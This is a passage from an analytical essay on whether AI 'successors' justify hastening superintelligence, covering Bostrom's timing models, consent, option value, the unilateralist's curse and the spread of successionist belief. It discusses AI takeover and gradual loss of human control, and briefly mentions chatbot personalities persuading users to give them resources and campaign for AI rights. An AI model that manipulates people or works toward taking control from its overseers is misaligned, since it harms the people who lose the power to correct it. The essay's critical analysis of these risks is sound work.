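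This comes close to an argument from successors. An AI that cooperated well with other civilizations could please the host even if it hadn't been built to do what humans want. Its value would lie partly in what it did for those civilizations. Someone who accepts this has a further reason to set v high, but only for an AI that is modest and cooperative. Bostrom suggests that giving an AI goals that limited resources can satisfy might be easier than aligning it fully with human wishes.

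Bostrom then considers whether the host would want superintelligence soon. A delay in itself seems to matter little, since a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. He is more concerned that a delay could prevent superintelligence from ever being built. Humanity might die out first, or some regime might impose permanent stagnation, for example by using AI to censor dissent and detect lies. He thinks the current yearly risk of permanent stagnation may not be that low.

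The kind of delay matters greatly, as Bostrom illustrates with two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its nearest competitor works out how to build superintelligence and voluntarily stops to check its safety measures. This pause is probably self-limiting, because the competitors will catch up. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban running any advanced AI model. During those six months, public feeling may harden and the agencies enforcing the ban may grow more powerful, so the ban is more likely to become permanent.

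We can add this to the model as k, the chance that a wait never ends. Suppose v and u are zero, and a world that never builds superintelligence is also worth almost nothing, because it eventually dies out without leaving Earth. With the original numbers and a background risk of 0.1 percent, the 20-year wait is still better if k is below 27 percent. With a background risk of 1 percent, k has to be below 13 percent. For Bostrom's first pause, k is almost certainly below these limits, but it might be above them for his second.

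The assumption that such a world is worth almost nothing makes sense for someone who wants to fill the galaxy with good lives. But someone partial to humans might think humanity had done very well if it flourished on Earth for another hundred million years without superintelligence.

Bostrom thinks that when an AI is created may have an important effect on its character, but finds it very unclear whether an earlier or a later AI would suit the host better. With more time, researchers are more likely to have solved alignment. But an earlier AI would appear when there was less spare computing power, so its abilities might grow less explosively and people might keep up more easily. He also doubts that we know whether the host would prefer an aligned AI. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that want ever more resources, he thinks the host might prefer us to solve alignment first.

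Bostrom therefore concludes only that the host probably dislikes delays that make it significantly more likely that we never build superintelligence. This is a much weaker claim than that we should go as fast as possible. He also says he hasn't covered every relevant argument, so this conclusion isn't his overall verdict on when to build superintelligence.

### Hurrying for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the best-known recent argument for moving quickly, which doesn't mention successors. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the main danger of waiting is that they will die of old age and disease. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

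His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, everyone might face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, and would live for about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the AI kills everyone. An immediate launch increases life expectancy compared with never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

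The highest acceptable risk also depends on whether people care as much about distant years as about near ones. At his discount rate of 3 percent, each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, so 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 years now, and the 40 years without AI are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 percent.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait, since a choice between launching now and never launching is artificial. His formula closely resembles Binder's, but it uses the yearly chance of an ordinary death, 2.5 percent, in place of background risk. If safety research removes 10 percent of the AI risk each year, the highest acceptable risk at launch is about 19 percent, compared with 1 percent in Binder's example.

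In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years if the risk of annihilation starts at 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, and 3.9 years if research removes half each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about 8 months at the slower rate of progress and 2.6 years at the faster one. Very slow progress on safety can favor an early launch because waiting gains little.

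A successor could justify as much risk as these medical benefits only if it were extraordinarily good. For Binder's limit to rise from 1 to 19 percent, v would have to be about 0.95. A person who favors speed for the medical benefits isn't relying on a fallback, and she might not care what happens after everyone now alive is dead. Showing that AI successors could have rich lives wouldn't strengthen her argument.

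Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish the time until developers can build superintelligence from any pause before they deploy it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use its abilities, and then to slow as the easy improvements run out. In many of these models the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

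He warns that a clumsy pause could do more harm than good. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If computers kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously abrupt. As in his earlier paper, he finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, but he notes that the leader in a close race has little time to spare, and he currently estimates any lead at a few months.

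In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker also argues from the interests of people alive today. Everyone alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, he writes, and AI offers the only plausible escape. He describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". If we had to choose between stopping AI entirely and developing it at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it. He believes most people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

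The timing of a death matters more than Decker allows. If an AI kills an eight-year-old who would have lived to 80, she loses 72 years, while her great-grandmother may lose only two. Decker replies that the dead can't mind being dead. But if that makes early death unimportant, it also makes immortality much less valuable, and immortality is what he offers in return for the risk.

Decker mentions successors only in passing, saying that someone who thinks AI matters for its own sake because it has experiences would favor developing it. That follows only if she also thinks its experiences would be good and that rushing wouldn't make them worse.

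The economist Chad Jones has modelled a similar choice, which Houlden (2024) explains in *The AI Dilemma*. In the model, people can switch AI on for some number of years. While it is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but there is a constant yearly risk of extinction. When they switch it off, growth stops. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, 40 years of growth would carry a total risk of about 33 percent.

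According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time in this model depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. Someone who already has ten houses gains little from an eleventh, but has as much to lose by dying as before. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. This is again a benefit to humans, and it doesn't depend on there being any successors.

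### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's conclusion is more limited, since he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He had originally planned to study the best timing for reducing existential risk as well, but left that out to keep the paper from growing even longer.

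Several critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object to leaving humanity's future out of the calculation. One argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. The critic adds that existing people care about humanity's future, so counting only their own years of life doesn't capture what they want. Another gives the examples of people wanting their children to be happy and not wanting the world to end.

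Bostrom answers that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. That is reasonable, but someone who combined the parts would have to weight them, and on an impersonal view even a small reduction in the risk of losing a vast future can outweigh many ordinary lifetimes. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays in technology could in theory be best on an impersonal view if they reduced existential risk.

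One commenter doubts that most people care much about the distant future. Few save for remote descendants, birth rates are falling, and people in one survey didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. Critics reply that governments plan for nuclear waste and the climate over periods longer than a lifetime. Bostrom notes that governments spend far less on these than on the present population. But people who care less about future generations may still care about extinction, and Bostrom's calculation gives those generations no direct weight.

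### If successors would be as good as humans

An argument for haste can also combine the value of successors with the interests of people alive today. The usual impersonal case for delay is that extinction would destroy a future that might last billions of years, while a delay would only postpone it slightly, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long delay. Someone who shares Barnett's favorable view of unaligned AI can use that view to challenge this case.

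The value of the long-term future is a strong reason to prevent an asteroid strike that would wipe out all complex life. A hostile AI, however, might continue civilization without us. If its future would be about as valuable as ours, preventing a takeover would save little impersonal value. The main consideration would then be the people alive now, many of whom would benefit from faster medical progress.

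Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone from 2 to 1 percent. If 68 million people die each year and AI would have saved them all, 680 million people die during the pause who would otherwise have lived, or about 8.3 percent of the world's population. The lower risk saves 1 percent of the population on average. On these assumptions, a pause benefits people alive today only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. The assumptions favour an earlier launch, since new treatments take years to test and distribute, and many deaths come from accidents and violence.

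Here, unlike in a fallback, the successors matter because their value removes a reason to wait. The reason to hurry comes from the benefits to living people. The argument needs both parts. If v is clearly below 1, the impersonal case for delay returns and is surprisingly strong.

Suppose AI successors would be worth 90 percent as much as humans, and a 20-year delay would cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point. The delay would then save 0.1 percent of the expected value of the future. If that future would last a billion years, the delay would lose only about 0.000002 percent of it. With no background risk, the delay is worthwhile unless the successors would be worth less than humans by under about one part in 500,000.

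A defender of haste could answer that we don't know whether AI successors would be better or worse than humans. If the possibilities balance exactly, v averages 1 and the impersonal case for delay disappears, but uncertainty alone doesn't make them balance. Someone who expects most AIs to feel nothing or to want something worthless should use an average well below 1, even if she admits that a few might be wonderful.

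She might also compare a takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. Older people lose control of the future, often to young people whose values they dislike. But their successors don't usually kill them, and parents have about 20 years to influence what their children will be like. Someone who takes the comparison seriously should want a similarly long childhood for an artificial successor, before it has the power to replace anyone.

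## Irreversibility, consent and incentives

The timing model assumes a single planner who knows how valuable a successor would be and decides for everyone. Real developers don't know this, nobody has authorized them to decide for everyone, and several of them could launch an AI without asking the others. These objections to haste would remain even with better estimates of the background risk.

### Keeping the choice open

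Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even to an AI that is probably a good successor, because of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until we know more. People with an aligned AI can think for as long as they like and still hand over the universe later, but once they hand it over, they can't take it back if they change their minds. Christiano sees no sign that, before we build AI, we will have satisfactory answers about what kind of life we want to exist.

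This argument applies even to someone who thinks successors would probably be better than us. Suppose she believes there is a 90 percent chance that a successor's future would be worth 1.2 and a 10 percent chance that it would be worth 0.2, while a good human future is worth 1. Handing over now is worth 1.1 on average, which is better than never handing over. But if she first found out which kind of successor it was, she could accept the good one and keep the human future instead of the bad one, raising the average to 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.18.

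But waiting keeps options open only if civilization survives the wait. With these numbers, and assuming nothing of value remains after extinction, waiting is better only if the chance of surviving it is above 93 percent. It would be worth waiting up to about 70 years for the answer if the background risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, but only seven years if it were 1 percent. If she had only an even chance of ever learning the answer, these limits would be about half as long.

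The reply is weaker against Christiano's own comparison between two AIs, because an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and pandemics while people made up their minds. The reply matters more if nobody knows how to align an AI yet, because keeping the option open then means doing without superintelligence for a while.

An unaligned AI might also keep thinking about ethics and remain willing to change course. That would preserve some options, but the AI would choose among them, and we couldn't count on it to choose anything we would endorse.

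Whether a handover is irreversible depends on what people hand over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it distinguishes between levels of control. A transport minister who lets an AI write the railway timetable has given up a low-level decision, but she can still decide that the country needs more buses. The paper counts becoming unable to change one's goals as one way to lose control. If people can still change the AI's highest goals, they have only delegated work to it, and the argument from option value hardly applies.

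Keeping control may be harder than this makes it sound. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that OpenAI published as the author's own view, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happens throughout the economy, humans could lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. The newsletter essay *Being Against Handoverism* claims that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to letting AIs take charge is either worse or too unstable to last. If so, an aligned AI might keep our options open for much less time than Christiano hopes. But that is a reason to slow the competition down, not to abandon the option early.

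Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that humans could become much wiser, both individually and together. If a much wiser humanity chose to hand over control after reflection, that would be very different from losing it through competition. One reader thinks this concedes too much, since some future humanity might want almost anything. The reader doubts that most people would want their descendants to dwindle to nothing even if human intelligence had reached its limit.

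### Deciding for everyone

If a developer launches an AI with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is about 800 million, and almost none of the people at risk had a say. We let drivers impose a risk of death on pedestrians, but that risk is tiny, most people benefit from roads, and voters can change the speed limit. A launch meant to leave a successor behind is much harder to defend on these grounds, because the people it kills get nothing from the successor.

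Very few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun argues that their personal beliefs can therefore determine decisions that affect all of civilization. A minority of them hold what she calls "successionist-lite" views, meaning they don't mind, or even prefer, a future where AIs are in charge. In the Jacobin magazine article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio responded to Page and Sutton by saying they were "playing dice with humanity's future", which he personally thought should be a crime.

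One can object to a handover on these grounds even if the AI would govern well. In a statement that *Being Against Handoverism* quotes in full, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denies wanting AI to govern and compares government by AI to autocracy. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if they were right, we should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguishes government by AI from letting an AI design a cancer drug, which he thinks is often clearly desirable.

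Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has also said that we shouldn't be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These statements are some evidence that the leading companies don't officially aim for succession, but weaker evidence of what they will do under competitive pressure, which is Ball's concern.

Surveys give a rough idea of how the public views extinction. In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants generally thought we should prevent human extinction, but most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent deaths than between 80 and 100 percent. More of them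 considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about its long-term consequences. So people seem to object mainly to the killing, which a successor wouldn't undo.

A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, was more directly about AI. About 64 percent wanted developers to build superhuman AI only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. Only about 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. Neither survey shows how many people would accept a good successor if humanity were dying out anyway, or how much extra danger they would accept to prepare one.

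A defender of haste can reply that future beings have no vote either. If we die out without a successor, the beings who might have lived will never be able to object. But we wouldn't think it fair for one generation to vote to poison the rivers just because later generations couldn't object.

But people who will live by those rivers anyway have a claim against whoever poisons them. It is much less clear that we wrong an AI by never creating it. Someone who holds the total view will still count the happiness it would have had, but she should also count the future humans who would never exist if the launch went wrong, and who have no vote either. If future beings need someone to speak for them, an AI company has no better claim to do so than anyone else.

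Not everyone consents to a delay, either. Someone dying of cancer might well want to take the chance that a superintelligence could cure her, and a pause would deny her that chance. No policy will get unanimous agreement, but voters can end a pause next year if they think it was a mistake. People who believe that AIs would make much better use of the universe can also campaign for humanity to give AIs most of it voluntarily. That would be slow, but they would at least have to persuade people.

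### When the most extreme estimate decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when each of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everyone. For example, if any one developer can launch an AI, preventing a launch requires all of them to hold back. The decision therefore depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate of the launch's benefits, even if the estimates are right on average.

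Suppose five developers all accept the original numbers in the timing model, including a background risk of 1 percent a year. With those numbers, hurrying is better than waiting if the AI's future would be worth more than 0.29. The developers estimate this value at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is 0.17, so if the average is correct, they should all wait. But the fifth developer launches, because its own estimate is above 0.29, even though the other four wait.

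They might also disagree about the background risk. Suppose all five think the AI's future would be worth 0.25, in which case hurrying is better if the background risk is above 1.1 percent a year. Their estimates of that risk are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 percent, which average 0.7 percent. Again, four wait and one launches. So the first to launch will tend to be the developer who is most optimistic about AIs or most pessimistic about humans.

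The problem gets worse as more developers become able to launch. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five developers, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty. Real developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes won't be independent. This makes it less likely that just one of them will wrongly go ahead, but more likely that all of them will.

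If the five developers voted and launched only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41 percent to less than 1 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people in this position defer somewhat to the group. Even without a vote, a developer who finds that nobody else wants to launch should treat this as evidence that she has misjudged something.

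One reply is that the unilateralist's curse can also work in the opposite direction. If every developer had a veto, the one most afraid of AI could block a launch that would have gone well. A majority vote among developers mostly avoids both problems, although developers are only a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

A more common reply is that somebody else will launch anyway. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. If a reckless rival were certain to launch next month, a more careful developer might reasonably go first. But if all five developers reason like this, each is hurrying because of the other four. The unilateralist's curse requires somebody to misjudge the value of launching, whereas in a race all five could correctly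 believe that an early launch is bad for the world and still launch early.

### Relying on the fallback

A person who believes in a good fallback has less reason to prevent extinction. If survival is worth 1 and the fallback is worth f, cutting the risk by δ gains only δ(1 − f). This does no harm if she is right about f. But suppose she thinks f is 0.9 when it is really 0.1. A project that would cut the risk by ten percentage points then seems to her to be worth 0.01, when it is really worth 0.09. She would reject it in favor of anything else that seemed worth 0.02.

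In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett tentatively concludes that, from a total utilitarian perspective, work on aligning AI is plausibly about neutral in value. He thinks it is much more clearly beneficial if we care about preserving the human species or about people who already exist. Someone who accepts his view and cares only about impersonal value might stop funding alignment research, which would be a terrible mistake if AI successors turned out to feel nothing.

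It would be easy to make such a mistake. Christiano says he is a bit scared of the whole topic because it seems to let people hope for the best without any real justification. We only get to build AI once, so experience won't correct a false hope in time. The AIs may also influence our judgment. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT-4o's personality have already persuaded people to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. He warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy.

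A fallback is probably less likely than insurance to make people careless, because it doesn't benefit anyone now alive. A homeowner with fire insurance may be careless with candles because she will get money if the house burns down. An AI developer who dies in a takeover gets nothing from the successors' happy lives, so he still has a selfish reason to prevent it. The people most likely to become less careful are those who care a great deal about impersonal value. They are probably a small part of the population but may be more common among those who decide how to build AI.

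### Expecting to fail

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at a big lab. He thought that nobody could stop superintelligence any more and that humanity would end up permanently under the rule of an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't want this outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, that everyone might die. In the terms used earlier, he had given up on H and was settling for S because it was better than N.

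Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her impression that such views are common there is weak evidence. But *Being Against Handoverism* also quotes her as saying that some people there want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If enough people in that position expect to be unable to stop, that expectation could contribute to their failure.

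Suppose the risk of losing humanity is 30 percent if everyone who could help tries to prevent it, and 90 percent if nobody does. Suppose also that people try only if they think we will probably survive. If they all expect a risk of 30 percent, they try, and the risk is 30 percent. If they all expect 90 percent, they give up, and the risk is 90 percent. Their estimate is accurate either way, but in the second case giving up caused two-thirds of the risk. Giving up was also a mistake by their own standards, since reducing the risk by a percentage point is just as valuable when survival is unlikely.

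Pessimism may also be comforting. One reader of Kulveit's post wonders whether they find comfort in their own high estimate of the chance of doom. Further bad news hurts less when things already look very bad, and it is a relief to think that your own failures probably won't make the difference.

None of this shows that the pessimists are wrong about the risk. Pessimistic forecasts can also prompt prevention, as when a flood forecast leads people to build a higher wall. It would be foolish to believe the risk is low just to stay motivated. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by giving one estimate for what happens if people give up and another for what happens if they try.

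### Why people come to welcome succession

Kulveit wants to explain why belief in AI succession spreads, whether or not it is true. He looks at ideas roughly as a biologist looks at genes. His explanation goes like this:

1. People constantly combine and alter ideas. Most of the results go nowhere, but a few spread.
2. An idea can spread because it relieves the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict, whether or not it is accurate or useful.
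3. AI causes a lot of this discomfort. People who are speeding up AI usually know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they want to see themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and the prospect of extinction is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned to associate technology with progress.
4. Successionism relieves all of this at once. If AIs are our rightful heirs, the people who build them are heroes, history is on their side, and the future will be good.

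According to Kulveit, successionists build their view from older ideas. Some say that humans are cruel or stupid, so losing us would matter little. Some compare a preference for humans to racism, or describe AIs as our children. Others say that succession is inevitable, or celebrate the strong replacing the weak. He adds that AIs now spread some of these ideas, because a chatbot that seems conscious and talks about partnership with humans may win more attention and help.

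The post quotes Faggella, Moravec, Sutton, the investor Marc Andreessen and others expressing these ideas, but the quotations don't show why they believe them. Kulveit offers no survey or experiment, and a person can call AIs our children without feeling any discomfort about building them.

Several readers raised this sort of objection. Richard Ngo, who thinks the spread of ideas is an important subject, argues that one could write a very similar post about belief in AI safety. He also thinks it is bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments. Another reader points out that almost any belief could be discredited by explaining it in terms of the comfort it brings. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they have secret, important knowledge.

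Kulveit replies that successionism needs a special explanation because, unlike many popular ideas, it doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate. He also says that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, and that people with some philosophical training see clear mistakes in the arguments. That is some reason to think people hold the view for reasons other than good arguments. But Shiller, a philosopher, has defended a peaceful version in detail, so the general idea isn't held only by people who want to feel better about their jobs.

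Part of the theory could be tested. Kulveit expects the discomfort to be stronger in people who are socially closer to AI development, so successionism should be more common among people who build AI than among similar people who don't. But such a difference could also arise because people who already like the idea of artificial successors are more likely to build them. Surveying the same people before and after they join an AI company would help distinguish the two explanations.

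The journalist Sigal Samuel also wrote about successionists in a 2026 Vox article. She defines them as people who think AI is our rightful heir and could become our moral superior. They therefore believe it is wrong to restrain AIs or even align them with human values, and want us to hand over the world even if we go extinct. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, she discussed how this vision borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. This resemblance may help explain the idea's appeal, but like Kulveit's theory, it doesn't show that the idea is false.

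Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Samuel's definition and objects that the label hides a larger group. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism because they want the posthumans who replace our species to be transformed versions of themselves, for example as uploads. This can make successionists harder to count, because someone who wants to become an upload and someone who would welcome an unrelated AI might give the same answer when asked whether *Homo sapiens* should last forever.

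Press reports also tend to describe successionists without counting them. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline suggests a widespread secret wish, but the article claims only that some people in the industry are fairly comfortable with the idea of AI replacing us.

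Even if Kulveit is wrong about why people become successionists, he identifies a common mistake in their arguments. They defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. People can make the same mistake when they go from wanting a fallback to wanting AI sooner.

### Which fallbacks need haste

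Nearly every fallback has to be ready before a catastrophe, which is some reason to hurry. Whether we should hurry depends mainly on whether doing so makes the catastrophe more likely. An archive buried next year instead of in ten years could be useful after a disaster in between, and burying it early makes nobody less safe. Launching an AI nine years early might also leave a successor in time, but it would expose everyone to an AI that researchers had nine fewer years to make safe.

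| Fallback | Does hurrying endanger people now? | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Buried message or archive | No | Few, since we can dig it up again while we are here; a careless sender could include dangerous knowledge |
| Radio message | Probably not, unless hostile aliens receive it | Nobody can recall it, and one sender can decide for everyone |
| Life sent to other planets | No | Nobody can undo it, the animals that might evolve can't consent, and one rich person could do it alone |
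| Research on good successors and less harmful AI failures | Not directly | Could weaken prevention by making developers more willing to launch |
| Artificial successors, created only once they are safe and the public agrees | Much less than an early launch | Hard to reverse if they gain power; the promise of them could weaken prevention |
| Advanced AI launched early as a successor | Yes | Irreversible, imposed on people who haven't agreed, open to the unilateralist's curse, and likely to weaken prevention |

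Research on making AI failures less harmful has to be finished before anyone launches a dangerous AI, which is a reason to start it sooner. A later launch would also give it more time. But a company that learned how to make its AI less spiteful might then accept a higher risk of takeover. To guard against this, it could publicly commit to a maximum acceptable risk before it knew the research results.
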